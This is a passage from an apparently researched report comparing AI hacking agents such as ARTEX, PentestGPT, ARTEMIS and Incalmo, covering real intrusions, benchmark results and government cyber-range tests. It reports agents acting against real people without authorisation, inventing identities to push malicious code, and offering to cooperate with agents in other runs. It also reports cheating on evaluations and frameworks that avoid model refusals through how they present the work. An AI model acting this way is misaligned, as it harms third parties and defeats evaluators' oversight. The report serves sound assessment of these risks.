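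CERT-In wrote that AI found ordinary weaknesses, including passwords left in program code and control panels open to the internet, "faster, more exhaustively and at greater scale than human attackers". None of the organisations whose systems the AI companies' models entered noticed the intrusions until the companies told them. WorkOS was also slow to detect the researcher's ARTEX agent. The conspicuous log activity these agents generate helps defenders only if a person or another program is monitoring it.

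### The European Commission and the US intelligence agencies

TechRadar reports that an attack using ARTEX led the European Commission to shut down Sysper, its personnel system, and MyPMO, through which staff claim medical expenses. Infosecurity Magazine lists the incident among reported uses of ARTEX, but in the headline it cites, the Commission confirms an "AI-driven" attack, which could involve any agent. The outage is officially confirmed, but only press reports link it to ARTEX.

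The evidence that ARTEX was used is weaker for the attacks on the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. TechRadar writes only that the unidentified attackers "apparently" used it. Pplware's *O que é o Artex?* attributes the claim about the CIA to The Independent. The use of ARTEX in these attacks remains unconfirmed because there is no official statement or published trace of the software.

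### Skill, techniques and autonomy

The FBI says that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. Microsoft's judgement that ARTEX adds no new techniques makes this more plausible. Well-known techniques appear most often in language models' training data, so a beginner could most easily leave those to an agent.

Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said attackers mostly exploit known problems that nobody has fixed, "just with much greater speed and scale", according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. Google expects the frameworks' "low barrier to entry" to keep them popular.

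The remaining disagreement is about evidence. The best-documented users of ARTEX provide little support for the FBI's claim, because Storm-0940 and VAPOR PANDA have both operated since 2021 and could break into organisations without it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that ARTEX has allowed "low-resourced" criminals to carry out complex attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But an attacker who is short of money or staff can still be highly skilled. ARTEX helps experts who work alone as well as beginners, and only the beginners' success would support the FBI's claim.

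Check Point's databases offer some support for the FBI's claim, since several of their operators made basic mistakes and still got into other people's systems. The lone attacker behind the South Korean bank intrusions might be another example, but CrowdStrike's findings don't show what that person could have done without the agents. To confirm the claim from incidents alone, an investigator would need to know an attacker's ability before and after they started using the framework, which criminals rarely reveal.

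In September, Google said it had "not yet observed" attackers running fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. In November, it reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "without a human in the loop for the first time", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026).

Google found a framework called exploit_agent on an exposed server. It compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, identifies the flaw the update fixed, then writes and runs an exploit. The server also held data stolen from victims, and other records suggest that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

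A person was still involved. Comments in the settings file were in Russian, and one was an instruction for whoever was preparing the system to enter the model keys "here, not in the chat". Another described exploit_agent as a pilot. The server also contained separate scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, so the data may have been stolen with those scripts rather than by the autonomous system.

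Rohit Nambiar, the Google analyst who saw no evidence of fully autonomous hacking, was talking about whole attacks, whereas exploit_agent automates one demanding part of an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated and fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, or between about mid-February and mid-May 2027, though the headline gives only the earlier date.

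## Controlled tests of the open frameworks

When a framework breaks into a practice machine, the model inside it might have succeeded without the framework. To find out, a researcher can run the same model on the same tasks both inside the framework and in a simple loop with a terminal. If both runs have the same budget, the difference in their scores is what the framework adds.

Each of these conditions matters. A newer model would raise the score by itself, and a framework that makes ten times as many attempts would probably succeed more often even if its planner were useless. The plain version needs a terminal because a model that can only write text can't attack anything. Researchers also have to repeat the runs, since a model can solve a task one day and fail it the next. They can also remove one component at a time (an ablation). None of the published tests meets every condition, but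 several come close enough to be useful.

### Early results for PentestGPT and CAI

According to He and colleagues, PentestGPT's developers reported in 2023 that it completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 did alone. It also completed four of the ten machines they tried from HackTheBox's active challenge, for $131.50 in model fees, or about $33 per completed machine. The developers report in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) that they ranked in the top 1% of a community of more than 670,000 members. Many of those members are presumably beginners or people who rarely log in, which makes the ranking less impressive.

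PentestGPT relied on a person to type the commands. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) describes a demonstration in which one of PentestGPT's developers realised, without help from the model, that a firewall was making a tool fail. The paper concludes that human intelligence played some role in PentestGPT's success, but that the extent of that role is unknown.

Henke (2025), in *AutoPentest*, came closer to a controlled comparison by testing his own framework, running on GPT-4o, against using GPT-4o by hand through the ChatGPT website. On three HackTheBox machines, both approaches completed between 15% and 25% of the sub-tasks. The framework did slightly better, but with only three machines the difference could easily be chance. Using the framework cost $96.20, against $20 for a month of ChatGPT, so its main benefit was probably that nobody had to copy text back and forth.

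CAI's early performance claims also come from its own developers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested several models on CTF tasks and judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet the best. Their one-week bug bounty trial had no comparison group, so it can't show what the framework added.

### Thirteen frameworks against two plain agents

Peng and colleagues published the largest comparison in April 2026. They ran 13 open-source frameworks and two baselines on the same model, DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2. The baselines were the general coding agents Claude Code and Kimi CLI, each with a short prompt and a Kali Linux terminal.

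The tasks were 22 web challenges from a set of 104 released by XBOW, a company that makes automated penetration-testing software. XBOW had commissioned original challenges from penetration-testing firms and kept them private until release, which lowers the risk that a model had already seen the answers in training. Nine of the 22 were easy, nine medium and four hard. Each system tried every challenge twice and earned two, three or five points per success, depending on difficulty, so a perfect score was 130.

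| System | Easy (of 36) | Medium (of 54) | Hard (of 40) | Total (of 130) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 36 | 42 | 10 | 88 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 26 | 42 | 15 | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | 34 | 33 | 10 | 77 |
| SickHackShark | 28 | 39 | 10 | 77 |
| **Baseline: Kimi CLI** | 34 | 33 | 5 | 72 |
| **Baseline: Claude Code** | 28 | 36 | 5 | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | 34 | 24 | 10 | 68 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 |
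| newmapta | 30 | 24 | 0 | 54 |
| H-Pentest | 24 | 24 | 0 | 48 |
| Cruiser | 18 | 24 | 0 | 42 |
| CHYing | 22 | 18 | 0 | 40 |
| sub-agent-autopt | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 |
| VulnBot | 18 | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| PentestGPT (modified) | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Four frameworks beat both baselines, and the other nine scored below both. The best framework was 16 points ahead of the better baseline, while the worst was 51 points behind the weaker one.

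Two of the frameworks allow a closer comparison because they use the baseline coding agents. XBow-Competition uses Kimi CLI and scored five points more than plain Kimi CLI. The two had identical totals on the easy and medium challenges, so the whole difference is one extra success on a hard challenge. Tinyctfer uses Claude Code and scored one point less than plain Claude Code. With two runs per challenge, neither gap is good evidence that the frameworks' added design made a difference.

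PentestGPT's last place warrants some caution because Peng and colleagues tested a version that a separate open-source project had adapted to run without a person, not the developers' current release. Step budgets also differed, since each framework kept its own default limit.

The whole study used more than 10 billion tokens and cost over $2,500. DeepSeek accounted for most of the tokens but only a little over $700 of the cost. Comparison runs on other models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, used more than 500 million tokens and cost over $1,800. DeepSeek therefore cost roughly 7 cents per million tokens, and the other models roughly $3.60. This fifty-fold difference helps explain why the operators in Check Point's databases preferred DeepSeek.

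### Why elaborate designs lost points

Peng and colleagues can explain many of the scores because more than 15 people spent over four months reading the study's roughly 1,500 logs. Splitting the work among several agents often created problems that a single agent doesn't have. H-Pentest's three planners sometimes gave conflicting advice to the agent carrying out the work. CHYing's planner usually offered two routes, but the main agent took the one with the higher priority, so the second was wasted.

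Memory was another common weakness. H-Pentest started summarising its history at 6,400 tokens, a limit that a few long tool outputs can reach, and lost clues it hadn't used yet. CHYing's code included a tool for saving successful findings, but its developers had not connected it to any agent. Tinyctfer's agents often wrote notes, but the reviewers found only two cases of an agent reading them.

Restricting the model's tools also hurt performance. Tinyctfer makes the model write a Python script to test each idea, whereas the plain baseline could send a request directly from the terminal and see the full reply. In one challenge, Tinyctfer recorded a failed attempt only as "BLOCKED", while the baseline kept the website's error message, which contained a hint about what to try next.

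The two leading frameworks both use several agents, so using several agents isn't a problem in itself. CTFSOLVER first explores the website, then starts several identical agents with different suggestions and stops the rest when one succeeds, so the agents hardly need to communicate. LuaN1aoAgent's agents cooperate and share two structured records, one of tasks and one of causes and findings. LuaN1aoAgent had the best result on the hard challenges.

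Peng and colleagues removed the security knowledge base from six frameworks, and four of them improved. Cruiser gained 15 points and LuaN1aoAgent gained seven, while CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition lost four and six. Judging by the logs, searches of the knowledge base often returned material about a different kind of system and sent the agent in the wrong direction. A tested example of how a particular known flaw works was more useful, since in the challenge based on a published flaw, about 57% of attempts identified the flaw but couldn't exploit it. Villager's library of 4,201 prompts could therefore help or hinder it, depending on how well the search matches prompts to targets.

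### CyberStrikeAI and the untested platforms

CyberStrikeAI is the only one of the four tool platforms that Peng and colleagues tested. It solved most of the easy challenges, about half the medium ones and none of the hard ones, and scored 14 points below the weaker baseline. Removing its knowledge base raised its score from 55 to 61. Reducing its set of more than 100 tools made little difference, because the model wrote Python code when it lacked a specialised tool, though this worked less well on hard tasks.

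This result is independent but old. The researchers chose their frameworks by 1 January 2026, less than two months after CyberStrikeAI's first code appeared, and its developer has had time to improve it since.

HexStrike AI, Villager and ARTEX don't appear in Peng and colleagues' study or in any of the other comparisons below, all of which came out before ARTEX was released. The framework that attackers seem to use most therefore has no comparable score. The CyberStrikeAI result is a reason to doubt that HexStrike AI's long list of tools makes it powerful, but it isn't a substitute for testing HexStrike AI itself.

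### CAI against general coding agents

CAI's developers have since run a more demanding test of their own framework. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) compares several scaffolds running the same model, Alias Robotics' alias2-mini, each tested on 33 CTF challenges from Cybench, a public collection. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each solved 15. Mistral's coding agent and a compact scaffold derived from CAI each solved 10, and CAI itself solved 7.

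The result is unflattering to CAI, which makes it more believable, but it isn't a fair test of the design. CAI stops after 100 turns or $10 per run, and it issued only 386 commands, compared with 3,437 for Codex and 8,370 for Claude Code. It might have solved more challenges with higher limits. CAI's published total of $727 works out at $22 per challenge despite the $10 cap, so the cap and the total must count costs differently.

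Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI cost $104 per solved challenge and Codex $114, with total running times of 15.9 and 18.4 hours. These differences are far smaller than the lead "by an order of magnitude" that they claim for CAI on both measures.

The paper's main argument is that combining scaffolds works best because different scaffolds solve different challenges. Four scaffolds solved 17 challenges between them when they ran separately, and 19 when they ran together and shared their findings. The argument is plausible, but each arrangement had only one try at each challenge, so the extra two could be luck. The team also developed the software that combines the scaffolds, so it had a reason to look for a benefit.

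### Which failures better tools repair

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), Deng, Liu and colleagues, who developed PentestGPT, looked more closely at why frameworks fail. They tested five open systems: the original PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise, which specialises in company networks built on Microsoft's Active Directory. They used three sets of tasks. XBOW's 104 web challenges usually take one to three steps, while the 13 PentestGPT practice machines require a complete break-in. GOAD, a simulated company network of five machines, requires chaining five to ten steps across several machines.

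Two researchers read 200 logs of failed attempts, 40 from each system, and sorted the causes into two groups. In 42% of cases, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool, used one incorrectly or misread its output. Deng and colleagues call these capability gaps. In the other 58%, which they call complexity barriers, the agent had what it needed but still failed, for example because it forgot a password it had found earlier, pursued one route for too long or kept gathering information without acting on it.

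Better tools fix most of the capability gaps. When the researchers gave the original PentestGPT the tool instructions it lacked, its success rate on the web challenges rose from 27% to 38%. But the share of failures that better tools can fix depends on the length of the task. Better tools would fix 68% of failures on the web challenges, while 79% of those on GOAD remained whatever tools the agent had.

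Deng and colleagues argue that the remaining failures have a common cause, which is that agents can't tell how hard a route is while they are following it. Their new system, PentestGPT v2, therefore calculates a difficulty score for each route:

difficulty = 0.3 × H + 0.3 × (1 − E) + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × (1 − S)

All four inputs run from 0 to 1. H is the estimated number of steps left, relative to the other open routes, and E is the strength of the evidence so far. C is the share of the model's context window already in use, and S is the success rate on this route. If the route's score is above 0.6, the system gathers more information before attacking. If it is below 0.3, the system tries to exploit what it has found. Between 0.3 and 0.6, the model decides. If the score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the system abandons the route.

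Suppose an agent on a practice machine has a long route ahead (H = 0.9), weak evidence (E = 0.3), a half-full context (C = 0.5) and few successes (S = 0.2). Its difficulty score is 0.27 + 0.21 + 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.74, so it keeps looking around. It then finds a working password, which shortens the route (H = 0.2), strengthens the evidence (E = 0.9) and improves the success rate (S = 0.5). The difficulty score falls to 0.29, which is low enough for the agent to act.

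The team's ablation is the closest thing to the ideal test, because it starts with the bare model, GPT-5.2 in its extended reasoning mode, and adds one component at a time:

| Configuration | Web challenges solved | Practice machines (of 13) | GOAD machines (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a plain command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Plus better tool interfaces | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Plus planning by difficulty | 77% | 11 | 3 |
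| Plus memory outside the model | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools had the largest effect on the short web challenges and none on GOAD, where the gains came from planning and memory. Deng and colleagues added planning only after the tools were in place, so the table doesn't show how much planning would help with poor tools.

With the same model, the four older general-purpose frameworks solved between 50% and 61% of the web challenges, and the plain command line solved 54%. On GOAD, the frameworks took over one or two machines, and the plain command line took over two. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' finding that many frameworks add little or nothing to a good model.

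PentestGPT v2's lead is less certain, since its developers designed it, ran the tests and used the older frameworks' default settings. It was also tested outside their laboratory, in a HackTheBox season from May to August 2025, when no solutions were public. It completed 10 of 13 new machines and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. It solved all eight easy and medium machines, two of the three hard ones and neither of the two in the highest category. The improvement over the 2023 result of four out of ten reflects newer models as well as a better framework.

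The median cost of running PentestGPT v2 was 18 cents for a web challenge, $4.20 for a practice machine and $28.50 for GOAD, which took about three hours.

Some failures remain even with good tools and planning. The only practice machine that PentestGPT v2 couldn't break into used a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The difficulty score can't distinguish a new problem from an unsolvable one, so the system stopped trying after three attempts. Deng and colleagues also expect trouble with decoys that defenders set up to mislead intruders, and with operations that last weeks.

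### ARTEMIS on a live university network

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) worked with a large research university to run tests on its computer science networks, which have about 8,000 machines, instead of on practice machines. Ten security professionals each received $2,000 and had up to ten hours to find weaknesses. The researchers gave the same task to six existing agent set-ups and to ARTEMIS, their own open-source framework, in which a supervisor creates specialised agents and a separate component checks their findings.

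Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity, and a participant's score was the total across all findings. Severity points ranged from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. People and agents earned more for exploiting a weakness than for only confirming that it existed.

| Participant | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
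| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

The median professional scored 59. ARTEMIS with several models came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version beat five. CyAgent, a simple research scaffold, finished last with GPT-5. Three other agents found nothing, as Claude Code and the research framework MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo, a framework for attacks across several machines, got stuck in the first stage. Lin and colleagues left out PentestGPT and CAI because they considered both only partly autonomous, so this study doesn't show how either would do on a live network.

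Lin and colleagues report in their summary that ARTEMIS placed second and that "certain" variants cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional, while the $18 version used GPT-5 and finished in the middle of the field.

ARTEMIS also made more false reports than people did. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings. In one case ARTEMIS reported, based on a "200 OK" reply, that a default password had worked, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. The agents in the cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point examined made much the same mistake. Someone still has to check such reports, and the hourly figures don't include the cost of that work.

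The agents missed some weaknesses that people found easily. Eight of the ten professionals discovered a serious flaw in a remote-control web page for Windows machines, but ARTEMIS, which can't use graphical pages properly, reported minor faults on that system instead. However, both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that no person got into. Modern browsers refused to open the server's page, but the agents didn't need a browser. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its main difficulty was noticing a weakness in the first place.

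### Whether the model or the framework does the work

Whether the model or the framework matters more depends on how long the task is. On short tasks, the model usually matters more. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, the five open systems solved between 27% and 39% of the web challenges with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. The weakest system with GPT-5 therefore beat the strongest with GPT-4o.

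Deng and colleagues go further and argue that the differences between frameworks shrink as models improve. For instance, older frameworks summarised text because models could read only a little at a time, and newer models need this less. The evidence for this is modest. The gap between the best and worst systems fell from 12 percentage points to 9. On the practice machines, they report a gap of one machine with GPT-5, but that leaves out Cochise, which broke into four while the others broke into seven or eight.

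The framework has a clearer effect on long tasks. With GPT-5 on the university network, ARTEMIS scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent 19.4. On Cybench's short challenges, ARTEMIS and CyAgent with the same model were almost level, at 48.6% and 45.9%. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS helps a model organise a large job rather than giving it more security knowledge. However, the run times differed widely. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while ARTEMIS continued for the full ten hours that counted. Keeping a model working is a benefit of a framework, but a simple instruction to continue might have narrowed the gap in scores.

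A framework can also affect whether the model cooperates. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the university task, but ARTEMIS had no refusals with the same underlying models. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the software presents the work. Avoiding refusals could matter more to a criminal than a slightly higher benchmark score.

ARTEX's shared record and planner resemble the components that helped on long tasks, so ARTEX could plausibly improve a model's performance on such tasks. An attacker could probably do as well with a general coding agent on a web page with a common vulnerability. ARTEX's popularity doesn't prove that it improves performance, because people may choose it for being free and ready to use.

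### From test scores to criminal results

All these studies measure what software achieves on a target. To measure uplift, researchers would have to compare people who have the framework with similar people who don't. The university study compared professionals against agents but gave none of the professionals an agent. A free framework could score no better than Claude Code and still help a beginner who wouldn't have known how to set up Claude Code.

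The targets were also easier to attack than a well-defended company. The university normally has security controls, but its IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have stopped. Most CTF tasks have no defender. Defences can make a large difference. In the PACEbench test, reported by He and colleagues in 2025, every agent scored zero on tasks protected by a web application firewall, which filters hostile requests to a website. Newer models may do better.

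Familiar tasks can also inflate scores. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their 13 practice machines have public solutions, which may have been in a model's training data. In another study, cited by He and colleagues, success fell by 29% after researchers removed cases in which a model had apparently memorized the answer.

In other ways the tests may understate the danger. An attacker can try thousands of organisations and needs only a few to be badly defended, so a framework that fails on most targets could still be profitable. An attacker can also supply stolen passwords, as VAPOR PANDA's operator did, and skip the stage at which an agent would have failed. All the models in these studies are also older than Opus 5.5, which one ARTEX operator tried.

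A better experiment would randomly divide volunteers of known skill into two groups, give both the same model and a plain coding agent, and give one group the framework as well. Both would attack copies of a company network with working defences and staff trying to stop them. This would measure technical uplift fairly well, but not how much money a criminal would make, which also depends on finding a buyer for the stolen data and avoiding arrest.

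## How the frameworks compare with evaluators' test scaffolds

The studies of open frameworks mostly kept the model the same and changed the software around it. Government evaluators usually do the reverse, because they want to know how dangerous each new model could be. Their results can't show whether ARTEX beats a plain coding agent, but they are the best measurements of how far current models get through a whole network without help. How well they apply to real attacks depends on how the test conditions differ from an attacker's.

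### The AI Security Institute's agent

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a deliberately plain scaffold. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReAct-style agent, which alternates between reasoning in text and acting through a tool. The agent runs in Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, and has a command line and Python in tests that need a computer. It has no planner, specialist agents or database of findings.

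When the conversation passes 130,000 tokens, AISI's scaffold replaces the earlier part with a model-written summary. That threshold is about 20 times H-Pentest's, so AISI's agent summarises less often. A summary can still leave out a password the agent needs later.

AISI gives each attempt a budget of 50 million tokens for a CTF task and 100 million for a cyber range. The budget covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. The agent learns whether it has completed the task but gets no hints about partial progress.

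McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods that others could reproduce, and they treat the results as a lower bound on what the models can do. They acknowledge that a scaffold built for a particular kind of task can substantially change the scores. They also found that newer models usually reach their best performance only with large budgets, so a test with a small budget can hide progress.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limits each task in its suite of narrow cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens so it can compare models released over several years. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt, so its earlier failures on that task were due to the token limit rather than a lack of skill.

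### "The Last Ones"

AISI's best-known range is "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The agent starts with access to the network and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This requires finding other machines, exploiting vulnerabilities, stealing credentials, moving between subnetworks and figuring out how unfamiliar programs work. AISI divides the route into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

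No model had completed the range before April 2026. That month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a later version of the model had completed it in 6 of 10. By then, GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) had given AISI's first figure for GPT-5.5 as 2 in 10, and AISI's later post doesn't explain the change.

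The newer Mythos checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first checkpoint never completed it, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part, so its failure didn't show much about its ability to attack that equipment.

In July AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated in August, reports that the model completed the range in one of 10 attempts. By then four publicly released closed models had also completed the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

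| Model | Reported | Completed attempts | Average progress (of 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | Not given | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

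Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar performance. If two equally good models had nine completions between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a split of 6 to 3 or wider about 37% of the time. The newer Mythos checkpoint is probably better than the first, but the stronger evidence is that it also completed the second range.

By December 2026 the GPT-6 Astra models were solving AISI's hardest range in every completed run, so that range could no longer measure how much better the next model was. AISI had written in April that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models, and that it planned ranges with monitoring and a real-time response to attacks.

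### Incalmo

Incalmo, a research system from Carnegie Mellon University, gives the model much less direct contact with the tools. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), including a co-author at Anthropic, designed it after studying how other systems failed on networks with many machines. The best of those systems was an agent with a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help. *Incalmo* reports that 47% to 90% of this agent's tasks, depending on the model and network, were irrelevant to the attack, and that it carried out 6% to 41% of tasks incorrectly. An early mistake could limit the rest of the attack, because an agent that fails to enter one machine cannot find the machines behind it.

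Incalmo limits the model to five kinds of task: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for information and copying data out. The model writes a short program that requests these tasks. Ordinary software then translates each request into network actions, using existing security tools and a library of known exploits. The model decides where to go next but doesn't have to write exploits.

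Three services support this division of work. The first stores what the system has learned about the network. The model and the task software can query it, which keeps long tool outputs from filling the model's context. The second works out possible routes from the machines already under control to the model's targets. The third maintains control of those machines so the software doesn't have to break in again for every command.

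Singer and colleagues illustrate the process on a test network modelled on the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit agency. Claude Sonnet 4 requested a scan, and the software found vulnerable web servers. The model entered one, which was a dead end, and then tried the other. A search of the second server found login details for the company's databases. The model requested access to the databases and then the extraction of their data, and the software found a route out of the network.

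The team tested Incalmo on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. With Sonnet 4, it obtained at least one key file or machine in 37 of them, compared with 3 for the best command-line agent using the same model. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees. Incalmo also succeeded in most networks with smaller models such as Claude Haiku 3.5, which suggests that attackers can partly make up for a weaker model with well-made software for carrying out tasks.

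But Singer and colleagues built both Incalmo and the networks, and both focus on known vulnerabilities. Incalmo found nothing on the live university network used by Lin and colleagues, who blame its rigid task structure. A short list of reliable actions works well on networks that its designers anticipated, but an agent with a command line can try other actions when those fail, though it is more likely to make mistakes.

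### The two families side by side

ARTEX is the best-documented framework in attackers' hands, so it represents the public frameworks here.

| | ARTEX in attackers' hands | AISI's agent on "The Last Ones" | Incalmo in its developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Mostly inexpensive DeepSeek models | Leading closed and open-weight models | Sonnet 4 and several others |
| **Tools** | 13 basic tools, plus any the operator adds | A general-purpose agent's tools | Five kinds of task, carried out by prepared software |
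| **Number of agents** | A planner and many workers | One per attempt | One planning model and several task programs |
| **Token budget** | Whatever the operator will pay for | 100 million per attempt | No token limit given; a time limit applies |
| **Number of targets** | Up to 200 or more organisations | One network of about 20 machines | 40 networks, tested separately |
| **Defenders** | Vary by victim | None | None |
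| **Human help** | Goals, stolen credentials and changes of priority | A goal and access to the network | A goal and a range of addresses |
| **Who decides that a run succeeded** | The agents report, and the operator may check | A count of completed steps | Whether the system obtained a key file or machine |

The models differ in both strength and restrictions. AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models they compared with Kimi K3, to measure the most each model could do. An attacker normally gets the public version, with its refusals and account monitoring. This difference is smaller for open-weight models. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the tests.

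The difference in tools is smaller than the table suggests, because an agent with a command line can install other programs if it has internet access. AISI had allowed internet access in some range tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July exercise in which seven models made 122 runs on two ranges. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI now requires a reason before it gives an agent internet access, so its future agents may have fewer options than an attacker's.

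The term "multi-agent" is used loosely. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (Rahul Dev T Y and Nath, 2026) classifies Incalmo and CAI as multi-agent and PentestGPT as single-agent. But Incalmo's standard version uses one language model to direct conventional programs, while ARTEX uses language models at both levels. AISI's single agents also didn't always work in isolation. During the July exercise, one left public messages offering to cooperate with agents in other runs, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind.

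An evaluator needs a fixed token budget to compare models fairly. AISI's agent has to continue with the same network until it succeeds or reaches the limit. An attacker can spend more on an operation that seems close to succeeding, or stop paying for one that doesn't.

The number of targets affects what "success" means. AISI measures how often a model can break into one particular network. VAPOR PANDA had more than 200 targets, so it could fail against most of them and still succeed overall.

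Neither "The Last Ones" nor Incalmo's test networks have anyone trying to stop the attack, and AISI's agent isn't penalised for triggering security alerts. A real organisation may have a team that isolates the affected machine within minutes, or it may have nobody reading the alerts. AISI has separately run models on a copy of its own cloud systems, with the same detection and defences, and every model found something worth fixing. However, AISI ran that exercise to find weaknesses and didn't score it like a range.

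Human help can favour either the evaluator's agent or the attacker's. AISI gives its agent a foothold in the network, which an attacker has to obtain, but VAPOR PANDA's operator could supply old stolen keys that no agent would have found and could change the plan halfway through. Instructions also affect how an agent performs. In some of AISI's July runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the range by the intended route.

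AISI's method of scoring is much more reliable than an attacker's. Completed steps are evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own account, so an agent can't get credit for a step by misreading a server's reply, as happened in the failed cryptocurrency campaign. But an agent can sometimes reach a correct answer by an unintended shortcut. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

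### 100 million tokens and 1.4 billion

CrowdStrike reported that ARTEX's planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens during one VAPOR PANDA intrusion. Compared with AISI's budget, the figure is:

1,400 million ÷ 100 million = 14

CrowdStrike's figure for the attackers' token use is 14 times AISI's limit. It covers only the planners' input, while AISI's limit covers input, output and reasoning for the whole agent. Counting the planners' output and the other agents' tokens would make the ratio larger.

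A model generally doesn't retain earlier requests, so the software resends the conversation each time, and the same page of scanner output can count towards the token limit hundreds of times. If AISI's agent sent an average of 65,000 tokens per request, half the length at which it summarises, it would reach the 100-million-token limit after about 1,500 requests. If each request added 2,000 tokens of text, only about 3 million of the 100 million tokens would be new.

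A planner that sent 650,000 tokens with each request would use ten times as many tokens to make the same number of decisions. A large part of the 14-fold difference could therefore come from how ARTEX manages its conversations. Without the number of requests and their average length, the total doesn't show how much more the attackers' agents did. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same page can have a different token count in each.

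The tasks also differed. AISI's limit applies to one attempt on about 20 machines, starting inside the network. CrowdStrike's figure is what the group used against a real organisation, and there is no reason to think that intrusion was typical.

The comparison does show that an attacker could afford to use as many tokens as AISI's limit allows. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that a full 100-million-token attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those rates, 1.4 billion tokens would cost about $1,190, $644 and $17. A criminal could afford any of these amounts, though the actual price would depend on how much of the text was repeated.

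### Why evaluations may understate the risk

An evaluator who makes ten attempts can easily miss an ability that is valuable to a criminal. If an agent has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the probability that all ten fail is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the evaluator will probably report that the agent can't do the task. An attacker who runs the same agent against 200 organisations, with the same 1% chance at each, would average two break-ins. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

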